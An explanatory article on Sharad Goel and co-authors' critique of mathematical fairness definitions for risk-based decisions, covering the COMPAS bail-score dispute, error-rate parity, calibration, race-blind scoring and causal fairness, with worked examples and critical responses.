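# Sharad Goel's critique of formal definitions of algorithmic fairness

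## Which definitions of fairness does Goel criticise, and how did the dispute begin?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions guided by software treat groups of people equitably. Banks, hospitals and courts use statistical predictions about individuals, and computer scientists have proposed many mathematical conditions that a fair prediction or decision should meet. Sharad Goel and several co-authors argue that the most popular of these conditions can harm the groups they should protect. Goel is a professor of public policy who applies computer science to questions such as criminal justice reform. His official profile, Harvard Kennedy School's *Sharad Goel*, lists earlier appointments at Stanford in management science and engineering, computer science, sociology and law. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) is the longest statement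 of the argument. It runs to 117 pages in the Journal of Machine Learning Research, and Goel is the last of its five authors.

### From a risk score to a decision

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail until the court hears the case. In many places the judge sees a risk score, an estimate of how likely the defendant is to offend again if released. One widely used tool, COMPAS, rates defendants from 1 to 10. It uses more than 100 factors, including age and criminal history but not race, as Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues explained in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (2016), a Washington Post article that Goel co-wrote. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The judge still makes the decision, but defendants with medium or high scores are more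 likely to stay in jail.

The formal work studies decisions made by a rule instead of a judge. X is everything the decision maker can see about a person, and A is a protected attribute, a trait such as race or gender whose use in decisions is restricted by law. Y is the outcome. In the bail example, Y = 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime once released, and Y = 0 if not. The decision D is 1 for detention and 0 for release. A person's true risk is r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability of the outcome among people with the same visible characteristics, and a risk score s(x) estimates it.

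The simplest rule is a threshold policy, which detains everyone whose estimated risk exceeds a fixed level. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, an earlier paper under the same main title, derive that level by comparing costs and benefits. Suppose detaining a person has cost c and preventing a crime has benefit b. Detaining someone with risk r(x) has an expected benefit of r(x) × b, so detention is worthwhile only when r(x) exceeds c/b. A society that values preventing a crime at twice the cost of a detention would detain anyone whose risk exceeds 50%.

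### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Its reporters had obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and kept the 11,757 from the pretrial stage, where the county mainly uses the tool. They then matched the scores to later criminal records by name and date of birth. In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a recidivist is someone with a new arrest within two years, and a medium or high score counts as a prediction of one. Among defendants with two full years of records, the counts for the two largest groups were these:

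| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

The false positive rate is the share of defendants with no new arrest who were flagged. It is 45% for black defendants (805 out of 990 + 805 = 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 out of 1,139 + 349 = 1,488). The opposite error was more common for white defendants. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, 48% of the white group had a low score, compared with 28% of the black group.

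Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS (since renamed Equivant), answered that these were the wrong rates to compare. It preferred predictive values, which measure how often a given label turned out to be right. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% of white defendants (505 of 854) had a new arrest. Among those with low scores, 65% of black defendants and 71% of white defendants had no new arrest. The rates in each pair are not equal, but they are far closer together than the false positive rates. ProPublica replied that such figures describe how well the product serves its customers, mainly judges, and that things look very different to a defendant whom the software wrongly marks as a future criminal.

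*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica built its two-year dataset. The error raised the overall recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values, which Northpointe cited in its defence, but barely changes the false positive rates behind ProPublica's central finding.

Goel joined the dispute that October with the Post article. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reanalysed about 5,000 of the Broward County cases and found support for both sides. Among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white and 61% of black defendants reoffended, and the two groups' rates were roughly equal at all ten scores. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 42% of black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 22% of white defendants.

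### Definitions that limit disparities

Corbett-Davies and Goel put equal false positive rates and equal predictive values in one family of fairness definitions, called classification parity. Both measures come from the same four cells of a table like the one above, and each side in the dispute wanted one of them to be equal across groups. The family covers any measure computed from decisions and outcomes, including the share of people who receive the decision. The 2018 and 2023 papers also include the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender.

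Two definitions in this family get most of the attention. Demographic parity requires the same share of each group to receive the decision. This is written D ⊥ A, meaning that the decision D is statistically independent of group membership A, so knowing a defendant's race would not help anyone guess whether the court detained them. Equal false positive rates require the same independence only among people for whom the outcome does not occur, or D ⊥ A | Y = 0. COMPAS failed this condition in ProPublica's analysis. A 2019 Idaho bill, which never passed, would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates.

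Some decisions change the outcome of interest. College admission, for example, affects whether an applicant graduates, so researchers have written causal versions of these conditions with two potential outcomes. Y(1) is whether the applicant would get a degree if admitted, and Y(0) is whether they would get one from another college if rejected. Corbett-Davies and colleagues discuss three such conditions in the 2023 paper. Counterfactual predictive parity, Y(1) ⊥ A | D = 0, requires the share of rejected applicants who would have graduated if admitted to be the same in every group. Counterfactual equalized odds, D ⊥ A | Y(1), requires groups to have equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. Conditional principal fairness, D ⊥ A | Y(0), Y(1), W, requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who match on both potential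 outcomes and on a chosen set of characteristics W.

### Definitions that limit the influence of protected attributes

A different approach, blinding, keeps protected attributes out of the inputs to a decision. Suppose d(x) is the probability that the rule gives a person with characteristics x a positive decision, where x consists of the protected part a and everything else, x_u. Blinding then requires d(x_u, a) = d(x_u, a′) for any two groups a and a′. For example, two applicants who differ only in race must have the same chance of a positive decision.

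Race can still affect a blind decision indirectly. It may affect which schools a child can attend, which in turn affects test scores and then admission. Counterfactual fairness aims to rule out all such effects. It requires that the expected decision would be the same had the person belonged to another group, or E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X], where D(a′) is the decision the person would have received as a member of group a′. It is hard to define what changing someone's race means, so researchers sometimes change only what the decision maker perceives, such as the name on a job application.

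Path-specific fairness is a more general version of counterfactual fairness that forbids race from influencing a decision through certain causal paths but allows it through others. In the college example of Corbett-Davies and colleagues, race affects educational opportunity, which affects both an applicant's preparation for college and their test score. An admissions committee might accept the influence that runs through preparation but object to the direct path from opportunity to the score, which could reflect access to coaching or cultural bias in the test. To test the rule, one hypothetically changes the applicant's race, lets the change affect opportunity and then the score, holds preparation at its actual value, and checks whether the chance of admission changes. The requirement is E[D_Π(a′) | W] = E[D | W], where Π is the set of forbidden paths, D the decision, a′ the changed race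 and W the applicant information conditioned on. If Π contains every path from race to the decision and W is everything the committee sees, the rule reduces to counterfactual fairness.

### Where calibration fits

Northpointe's defence also drew on the calibration of its scores. A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same observed rate of the outcome in every group: Pr(Y = 1 | s(X), A) = Pr(Y = 1 | s(X)). The match at a score of seven, 60% against 61%, is an example. Calibration is similar to equal predictive values, but it compares people at each score, while predictive values are calculated for a few broader categories. Dividing a calibrated ten-point score into "low" and "higher" will generally produce somewhat unequal predictive values, which may partly explain why the Broward pairs are close but not equal.

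Many researchers treat calibration as a fairness requirement. Corbett-Davies and Goel listed it as a separate definition in 2018, but the 2023 paper does not. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reason that a score that may use group membership will be calibrated as long as estimation error is small, while a score that may not use it will usually be miscalibrated. Deciding whether to require calibration is therefore mostly the same as deciding whether to allow blinding.

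They call miscalibration and blindness equivalent "in practice", which is somewhat too strong. COMPAS does not use race, yet its scores are roughly calibrated by race. A race-blind model of healthcare costs later in the same paper is also calibrated. Blinding a model to an attribute makes it miscalibrated only where the attribute adds information that the other inputs lack.

### The incompatibility results

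The pattern in Broward County follows from arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends (its base rate), V the share of flagged people who reoffend, and T the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. True positives make up p × T of the group. For every V true positives there are 1 − V false positives, so false positives make up p × T × (1 − V)/V. Dividing by the 1 − p who do not reoffend gives

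false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × T.

If two groups have the same V and the same T but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives or catches nobody. In ProPublica's counts, the base rates are 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the white group had the black group's V (63%) and T (72%) but kept its own base rate, its false positive rate would be 27%, still well below the black group's 45%.

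Alexandra Chouldechova published a general result of this kind in 2017. As Corbett-Davies and Goel summarise it, a tool cannot have equal predictive values and equal false positive and false negative rates when base rates differ between groups. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem for scores. They showed that a score cannot be calibrated and also meet two "balance" conditions, except in degenerate cases such as perfect prediction or identical base rates. The balance conditions require people who would reoffend to have the same average score in every group, and likewise for people who would not.

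Many readers took the theorems as proof that society must give up one good thing to get another. Goel's own early account in the Post article was similar, describing "a mathematical limit to how fair any algorithm" can be. He agreed with Northpointe that a score of seven should mean the same for everyone, but he also argued that ProPublica's finding created an obligation to look for other policies, such as replacing money bail with electronic monitoring.

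By 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel had come to describe the theorems mainly as showing conflicts among criteria that are each flawed, and they denied that the theorems set any deeper limit on fair machine learning. Both this reading and the earlier one are compatible with the theorems, which show only that the criteria conflict. Whether the conflict matters depends on whether each criterion is worth satisfying, so Goel's later view needs a separate argument against each one.

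### From three definitions to two families

Goel and his co-authors developed those arguments over several papers. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) treated fairness as a constraint on a rule that otherwise maximises public safety, and measured how much the constraint reduced safety. In their 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel expanded this into a broader critique of three definitions: anti-classification (which the 2023 paper calls blinding), classification parity and calibration. They recommended treating similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate risk estimates available, but acknowledged that a single threshold would not suit every problem.

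The 2023 version replaced the three definitions with the two families above, moved calibration into the discussion of blinding, and added the causal definitions. It used diabetes screening and college admissions as running examples instead of bail. It also broadened the advice from using one threshold for everyone by default to weighing each policy's consequences directly. The main text no longer discusses the impossibility theorems.

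The largest addition was a set of theorems that draw on a 2022 paper by Nilforoshan and colleagues. They show that policies satisfying counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness or path-specific fairness are almost always strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that some feasible alternative is better under every utility function considered. The theorems do not cover demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the measure at the centre of the COMPAS dispute. The case against those two rests on an older argument about how risk is distributed within each group.

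## Why might equal error rates harm the people they are meant to protect?

The older argument is easiest to follow for a decision that affects only one person, such as whether to have a blood test for diabetes. As in the bail example, the threshold is the cost divided by the benefit. The cost is the money, time and discomfort that every tested patient bears, and the benefit is early treatment for those who have the disease. If the benefit of treatment is 50 times the cost of the test, doctors should screen everyone whose risk is above 2%.

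Corbett-Davies and colleagues chose this example for the 2023 paper because people broadly agree on what a good screening policy would achieve. Diabetes is not infectious, so one patient's test has little effect on anyone else, and in principle there are enough tests for everybody. The threshold policy that is best for each patient is therefore also best for the population. Any other rule tests some people who would be better off without the test or misses some who would benefit from it.

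### One threshold, unequal rates

The authors estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race, using about 15,000 American adults from a national health survey. They took their threshold from an earlier medical study, which recommended screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, whatever their race. By the formula above, that threshold values treatment at about 67 times the cost of a test. It produces different rates in the two groups they compared:

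| | Asian Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Have diabetes | 11% | 9% |
| Screened at a 1.5% threshold | 81% | 69% |
| False positive rate at a 1.5% threshold | 79% | 67% |
| Threshold that would equalise screening | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Screened at that threshold | 75% | 75% |

The 1.5% policy violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. Raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans would achieve demographic parity, but it would medically benefit no one. The roughly 6% of Asian Americans whose risk is between 1.5% and 2.2% would lose a test worth having, and the roughly 6% of white Americans whose risk is between 1% and 1.5% would get a test not worth having.

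The harm to each of these people is small, however, because their risks are all close to the threshold. If treatment is worth 67 times the cost of a test, an Asian American with a 2.2% risk loses, on average, a little under half the cost of a test by not being screened. A white American with a 1% risk loses, on average, a third of the cost of a test by being screened. Equal screening rates can therefore make both groups worse off, though the example does not show that they would be much worse off.

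### Inframarginality

Applying the same risk threshold to everyone can produce unequal error rates when groups have different distributions of risk. Suppose a court detains every defendant whose risk of violent crime is above 20%. In group A, 50 defendants have a risk of 10% and 50 have a risk of 30%. In group B, 80 have a risk of 10% and 20 have a risk of 30%. The court detains 50 people from group A, of whom 35 would not have offended. It releases another 45 who would not have offended, so the false positive rate is 35 out of 80, or 44%. In group B, it is 14 out of 86, or 16%.

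If the riskier half of group A had a risk of 60% instead of 30%, the court would detain exactly the same people, but the false positive rate would fall to 31% (20 out of 65). A court applies one standard if the margin, the level of risk at which it starts to detain people, is the same for every group. A false positive rate averages over everyone, including people far from that margin, so it also depends on how risk is distributed within the group. Economists and statisticians call this problem inframarginality.

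Two groups can have different false positive rates under a common threshold even when their base rates are the same. Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrated this in 2017 with two simulated populations that had the same average risk. The population with more high-risk people had both a higher detention rate and a higher false positive rate. The problem is therefore wider than the impossibility theorems, which concern groups with different base rates.

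Theorem 9 of the 2023 paper generalises the argument. Suppose that the best threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1 and that risk varies continuously within each group. Then for almost every collection of group risk distributions, no policy that maximises utility satisfies demographic parity or has equal false positive rates. Unlike the results on Pareto dominance, this theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the costs and benefits.

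"Almost every" has a technical meaning here. In the simplest case, there are finitely many combinations of characteristics and outcomes, and a distribution is a list of their probabilities, which add up to one. All the possible lists form a geometric shape. The exceptional lists, for which the best policy gives equal rates, take up none of its volume, just as a line takes up none of the area of a square. Even a tiny change in the distribution will usually break the equality. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a generalisation of this idea that also covers continuous distributions.

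The theorem concerns exact equality and does not establish how large the gap will be. A regulator who tolerated a difference of a few percentage points would accept a common threshold in many cases that violate exact equality. Goel and his coauthors write that the spirit of their critique also applies to approximate constraints, but its importance then depends on the size of the gap. In the diabetes data, the gap is 12 percentage points on both measures.

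### The cost of equal rates in Broward County

The 2017 study measured how much equal rates would reduce public safety, using the Broward County records from the COMPAS dispute. Corbett-Davies and colleagues built their own model of the risk that each of 3,377 black and white defendants would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. The model used all available information except race and predicted slightly better than COMPAS. They then compared several rules that each detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk.

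Without a fairness constraint, the safest rule is a single threshold. *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* proves that under either demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the safest rule has a separate threshold for each group. For demographic parity, this is because the court must detain the same share of each group, so it does best by detaining the riskiest members of each. The paper also tests a looser constraint, which requires equal detention rates only among defendants with a similar number of prior convictions. The table shows how much worse each constrained rule does than the single threshold. "Low risk" means that the single-threshold rule would have released the person.

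| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates at similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Under demographic parity, about 5 in every 100 defendants (17% of the 30% detained) would be in jail only because of the constraint, and an equal number of riskier defendants would be free.

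The single threshold also produces large racial gaps. It detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants not later arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Goel and his coauthors attribute the gaps partly to prior arrests, which are more common among the black defendants and strongly predict reoffending.

The crime figures need some caution because the study probably overstates how common violent reoffending was. It included only defendants who had either been arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent two years free without such an arrest. This rule resembles the error described in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, which also affects ProPublica's violent-crime file. The false positive rates should be more reliable, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend.

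To reach demographic parity, the court would have to raise the threshold for black defendants and lower it for white defendants. It would then jail more low-risk white defendants and release riskier black defendants, and the detention rate for black defendants would fall from 40% to 30%. Some of the additional crime might well have black victims, but the study did not estimate who the victims would be. The Broward results are therefore good evidence that equal rates cause harm, but much weaker evidence that the harm falls on the group the constraint is supposed to protect.

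### When the decision is a benefit

The 2023 paper has a case in which the disadvantaged group does lose. A hospital program gives extra help to patients with complex medical needs, but it has room for only 2% of patients. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used a synthetic dataset that closely mirrors the records of about 43,000 white and 5,600 black patients at an academic hospital. They predicted which patients would be in the top tenth for healthcare spending and enrolled the roughly 1,000 patients with the highest predicted risk. (Spending is itself a poor proxy for medical need.)

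In medicine, missing a sick patient is often worse than treating a healthy one, so a hospital might want equal false negative rates. Here the false negative rate is the share of high-cost patients whom the program fails to enrol. The authors equalised this rate while enrolling as many high-cost patients as they could:

| | Black patients enrolled | High-cost patients enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 205 | 758 |
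| Equal false negative rates | 113 | 747 |

Requiring equal false negative rates cuts black enrolment by 45% and enrols slightly fewer of the high-cost patients the program is meant to reach. Black patients in these data are more likely than white patients to have high costs, so more of them have a high predicted risk, and the unconstrained rule misses a smaller share of high-cost black patients than of high-cost white patients. Equalising the rates means raising the risk threshold for black patients and lowering it for white patients. Demographic parity has the same effect, and equal false positive rates also reduce black enrolment.

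The result reverses among women aged 25 to 34. Black patients in this group have lower costs than white patients, and the unconstrained rule misses a larger share of high-cost black patients than of high-cost white patients. Equalising the false negative rates therefore lowers the threshold for black patients, and more of them get into the program. The authors argue that even if a hospital applied the constraint only where it helps the disadvantaged group, it would have no reason to choose the particular number of black patients that equalises an error rate. Many other policies also enrol more black patients than the unconstrained rule does, and each strikes a different balance between enrolling black patients and enrolling high-cost patients.

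In both the Broward and hospital cases, equal error rates mean selecting fewer people from the group with more high-risk members. Whether this harms the group depends on whether people want to be selected. The group loses if selection means a place in a care program, but it gains, and others are worse off, if selection means detention. The claim that parity harms the people it should protect is therefore well supported for scarce benefits that go to the people at highest risk, but it does not automatically apply to punishments.

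### Do unequal error rates still reveal something?

Even if equal error rates are a bad target, a large gap might be a useful warning. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, defends a version of this view based on the ratio of false positives to false negatives. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS produced 1.5 false positives for every false negative among black defendants and 0.76 among white defendants. Hellman argues that such a difference gives important reasons to suspect unfairness, though she does not think it is unfair in itself.

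Inframarginality weakens this test, because the ratio also depends on how risk is distributed. In the invented court above, the same 20% threshold produces 7 false positives per false negative in group A (35 to 5) and 1.75 in group B (14 to 8). Corbett-Davies and colleagues also pointed out in 2017 that researchers studying human decisions use such statistics because they cannot see the decision maker's threshold. Researchers can inspect an algorithm's threshold directly.

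But a common threshold can also conceal discrimination, as a hypothetical case in the same study shows. Suppose a dishonest official wants to release every white defendant. The official's algorithm uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, with an average of 20%. White defendants have the same average risk, but the algorithm ignores their records and gives all of them a score of 20%. A 30% threshold then detains the riskiest black defendants and no white defendants. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but a comparison of false positive rates would reveal a disparity, since the rate would be zero for white defendants and above zero for black defendants. The authors conclude that one has to inspect the algorithm itself, which is compatible with Hellman's view that an error gap is a reason to investigate.

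The two sides also agree on some remedies. Hellman notes that more accurate algorithms would lessen the unfairness. The 2017 study recommends collecting more data to reduce errors. It also suggests raising the threshold for everyone or replacing jail with community supervision to limit the harm from mistakes.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people care about the cause of a gap as well as its size. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 participants to rate hypothetical cancer-prediction models for two racial groups. Participants preferred a final model with equal accuracy for both groups when models trained separately on each group were equally accurate, or when they had no information about the separate models' accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to consider a final model fairer if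 it kept the difference. This supports Goel's position only weakly, because the participants came from university mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data-science groups on LinkedIn, and they judged overall accuracy, not false positive rates or thresholds.

### Is one standard fair in an unequal society?

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green rejects the idea that a common threshold is enough for fairness. He contrasts formal equality, which means judging everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision, with substantive equality, which aims to remove the social conditions that keep some groups below others. He cites the 2017 study as an example of the formal approach. Even with a tool that predicted reoffending perfectly, courts would jail a larger share of black defendants, because past and present discrimination has created conditions in which black Americans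 are at higher risk of committing crimes. Green argues that the court would, in effect, punish black communities for an injustice already done to them.

This objection does not support equal error rates. A perfect tool has a false positive rate of zero in every group, and Green says explicitly that equalising error rates would not prevent the injustice. Green proposes reducing disparities that exist before the decision and reducing the harm that an unfavourable decision causes. For bail, the second could mean jailing fewer people before trial.

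Green also complains that research of this kind rules out structural reform from the start. That is not quite fair to the 2017 study, whose introduction mentions social services for released defendants and replacing pretrial detention with supervision, although its mathematics compares only detention and release. In the 2023 paper, Corbett-Davies and colleagues distinguish more clearly between estimating risk and deciding how to respond to it. They write that a 20% risk of violent crime does not determine what a court should do, and that rehabilitation may be an alternative to both detention and release. This concedes a good deal to Green. A common threshold may be the best way to decide whom to jail, but that leaves open whether the court should jail people for their predicted risk at all.

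### Whose costs and benefits set the threshold?

The case for a single threshold also depends on detention doing the same harm to everyone. If preventing a violent crime is worth five ordinary detentions, the threshold is 20%. If jailing a particular person does twice the usual harm, that person's threshold should be 40%. Goel and his co-authors, including the legal scholar Aziz Huq, acknowledge this problem in their 2017 study. Detaining the sole caretaker of young children arguably does more social harm than detaining someone without children. The same reasoning would support different thresholds by race if detention did more harm to black defendants and their communities.

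Goel and his coauthors replied that their formal results could accommodate unequal harms, but that such harms are hard to estimate for individuals. They suggested that judges might use discretion in unusual cases, provided this did not introduce new bias. By 2023 the concession was broader, allowing that a policymaker might reasonably set a different threshold for single parents as a group. Corbett-Davies and Goel had also accepted in 2018 that long-run effects can justify different standards. In lending, for example, such standards might improve the distribution of wealth.

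Thresholds that differ by race would probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The 2017 study counts this in favour of a single threshold. Huq's *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019) argues that constitutional doctrine is poorly suited to evaluating the racial effects of these tools. If so, the legal advantage of a single threshold is weak evidence that it is fair.

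Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of bias and fairness encode the interests of the decision maker, such as profit, instead of those of disadvantaged groups. The objection is serious for a lender's threshold, which may reflect only the lender's gains and losses. It applies much less to diabetes screening, where both the harms and the benefits fall on the patient. Bail is harder because much of the harm falls on the defendant while the public benefits, so a threshold that is best for society overall can still be bad for the people jailed under it.

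These objections count more against a single threshold than in favor of equal error rates. If detention is more harmful for one group, a court could raise that group's threshold in proportion to the harm. False positive rates would still depend on how risk is distributed in each group, so they would match only by coincidence.

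## What goes wrong when decisions must ignore race, or when goals conflict?

Using the same threshold for everyone treats people alike only if equal risk scores reflect equal risk, which may not be true when the scores ignore race. Suppose doctors in the diabetes example estimate risk from age and body mass index alone. Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans of the same age and body mass index, so the race-blind score is too low for Asian patients and too high for white patients. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that a 1.5% threshold on this score corresponds to an actual risk of about 3% for Asian patients and about 1% for white patients. Doctors would therefore fail to test an Asian patient with a 2.5% risk, who would benefit from testing, and would unnecessarily test a white patient with a 1.2% risk.

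Courts have a similar problem with gender. Women tend to reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, but COMPAS scores don't account for gender. In Broward County, about 55% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with about 65% of men. Across the scale, women reoffended about as often as men who scored two points lower. This gap matters most at the boundary between risk categories, where women who score 5 or 6 count as medium risk but reoffend about as often as men who score 3 or 4 and count as low risk. A court that took gender into account could detain fewer people, particularly women, without reducing public safety. Corbett-Davies and Goel noted in 2018 that Wisconsin had adopted gender-specific tools for this reason.

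Theorem 10 of the 2023 paper states the general result that no blind policy maximises utility if a protected attribute adds information about risk that the other inputs lack and some people have risks near the threshold. A blind score gives the same value to people whose true risks are on opposite sides of the threshold, so any decision based on it is wrong for some of them.

### How much does blinding cost?

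Theorem 10 does not establish how large the loss is. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge, citing research by Coots, Goel and others, that the loss is sometimes smaller than one might expect. Like demographic parity, blinding mostly changes decisions for people near the threshold. Even an Asian patient with a 3% risk who goes unscreened loses, on average, only about the cost of one diabetes test. This is less reassuring for bail, because a woman jailed on an inflated risk score bears all the harm of detention herself, even if the net loss to society is small.

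Goel and his coauthors also give reasons to accept the loss from ignoring race or gender. Race-specific medical scores might encourage false claims about inherent differences between races. Gender-specific scores in court might reduce trust by suggesting that men and women face different standards, although a gender-blind score arguably does hold them to different standards. The law sometimes forbids using these traits at all. Goel himself has worked on hiding race from prosecutors who decide whether to charge someone. He objects to treating blindness as fair by definition, without checking what is lost.

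Blinding also fits poorly with another popular demand, that developers train models on data from every group. If race adds no information beyond the other inputs, a model trained on enough white men could in principle learn how those inputs relate to risk for everyone. Representative data are most valuable when race does add information, which is also when the case for using race is strongest.

### Calibrated scores can still discriminate

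Including race or gender in a model usually restores calibration, but a calibrated score can still be discriminatory. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrated this with redlining, the illegal practice of denying people loans because of their neighbourhood. Suppose a bank rejects anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 15%. In the ZIP code where most black applicants live, half the applicants of each race have a 5% risk and half have a 35% risk. In the ZIP code where most white applicants live, everyone has a 10% risk.

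A bank that looks only at ZIP codes gives everyone in one area a 20% risk of default and rejects them all. The score is calibrated, because black and white applicants there default equally often. Yet half of them had a risk of only 5%, and the bank would have lent to them if it had looked at their incomes and credit histories. It gives up profit to avoid lending to black applicants, which economists call taste-based discrimination.

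Careless measurement can have a similar effect. Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained a diabetes model on inaccurate ages and body mass indexes for Asian patients, which pushed the estimates towards the group's average of 11%. The share of Asian patients above the 1.5% threshold rose from 81% to 97%. More of them would have had unnecessary tests, even though the scores were still calibrated. An auditor therefore also has to check whether the designer ignored or mismeasured information that separates high-risk from low-risk people.

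### When causal fairness becomes a lottery

Counterfactual and path-specific fairness restrict decisions more than blinding does, and Theorem 11 shows how severe the restrictions can be. In the college example, the committee sees only each applicant's race and test score, and the strict version of path-specific fairness applies separately to every combination of the two. Within each combination, applicants must have the same average chance of admission as they would have had if their race, and therefore perhaps their score, had been different.

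Suppose there are two groups, A and B, and that changing race affects different people differently. Among applicants with any given score, at least a few would have had each of the other possible scores. The argument then has four steps:

1. Find the kind of applicant with the highest chance of admission. Suppose they are in group A and their chance is 60%.
2. Hypothetically move these applicants to group B, where their scores would vary widely. Fairness requires their average chance of admission to remain 60%.
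3. Nobody has a chance above 60%, so the average can be 60% only if every score in group B carries a chance of exactly 60%.
4. Hypothetically move any other applicant from group A to group B. Everyone there has a 60% chance, so fairness requires this applicant to have a 60% chance too.

The committee must therefore run a lottery that ignores academic preparation, even if it has enough places for everyone.

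The third step fails if changing race would shift every score by the same amount. If the shift were 5 points, each applicant would have only one counterfactual score, and the committee could admit people by score with thresholds 5 points apart. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reasonably consider a uniform effect unlikely. The result also changes if the committee sees a trait that race does not affect, such as age. It could then admit people by age, though still not by score. Theorem 11 does not cover versions of path-specific fairness that condition on less information than the committee sees.

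Few people who worry about unequal access to test coaching want colleges to ignore preparation. The theorem is a strong objection to the strict formula but a weak one to the concern behind it. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), a commentary on an article by Cheng about mostly non-causal definitions, defends causal methods because they help explain why and how unfairness arises, and recommends them for administering, scoring and interpreting tests. Goel's argument is compatible with these uses. A testing company could use causal analysis to find and replace a biased question without anyone requiring admissions decisions to satisfy path-specific fairness.

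### One million applicants and two goals

College admissions, unlike diabetes screening, have no agreed best policy. Members of an admissions committee may agree that academic preparation and diversity are both good but disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. To examine whether a formal definition of fairness could settle such disagreements, Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated one million applicants to a college with places for a quarter of them.

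A third of the applicants belong to a target group that has, on average, fewer educational opportunities. Opportunity improves preparation, and both improve test scores, which also contain random noise. Preparation and admission both raise a student's chance of getting a degree. An applicant whose preparation is zero on the simulation's scale has a 50% chance if admitted and a 38% chance if rejected. The committee wants to admit many students from the target group. It also wants a high total academic index, which is the sum of admitted students' chances of getting a degree, as estimated from race and test score.

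Each possible policy is a point on a graph, with the number of target-group students on the horizontal axis and the total academic index on the vertical axis. A policy is on the Pareto frontier if no feasible alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. Committee members can reasonably disagree about which policy on the frontier to choose, but they should all reject a policy below it if another is better on both goals.

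Goel and his coauthors tested counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness, principal fairness, counterfactual equalized odds and counterfactual predictive parity. Every policy that satisfied any of these definitions was below the frontier, so the committee could have admitted a class that was both better prepared and more diverse by dropping the definition. Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness allowed only lotteries, as Theorem 11 implies.

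### More conditions than thresholds

The authors chose the numbers in the simulation, but Theorem 17 shows that much of the pattern holds in general. Within each group, all committee members prefer applicants with a higher academic index, so an efficient policy admits each group from the top down to some threshold. With two groups, once the committee sets one threshold, the number of places determines the other. That single choice sets the balance between preparation and diversity.

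Counterfactual equalized odds adds two conditions, one for applicants who would graduate if admitted and one for those who would not. The committee has only one free choice, and meeting the first condition determines it, so the second condition holds only by coincidence. Therefore, for almost every distribution, a policy that satisfies the definition is strongly Pareto dominated. Similar arguments apply to conditional principal fairness and to versions of path-specific fairness that Theorem 11 does not cover.

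Demographic parity and equal false positive rates each add only one condition, so a policy can satisfy either and still be on the frontier. In the hospital example, demographic parity was off the frontier in the full population but on it among women aged 25 to 34. Counterfactual predictive parity also adds only one condition, but Proposition 20 shows that it is always off the frontier in a family of cases where the target group has a lower average graduation rate, which is a common reason for seeking diversity.

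The abstract of the 2023 paper is therefore somewhat too broad in stating that both families of definitions typically lead to strongly Pareto dominated policies. For demographic parity and equal false positive rates, the general support for this claim is Theorem 9, which assumes agreed costs and benefits.

Theorem 17 has its own restrictive assumption, that committee members rank applicants within each group in the same order, even if they disagree about the balance between groups. If one member values test scores and another values musical talent, the theorem does not apply. It also does not establish how far below the frontier the fair policies are.

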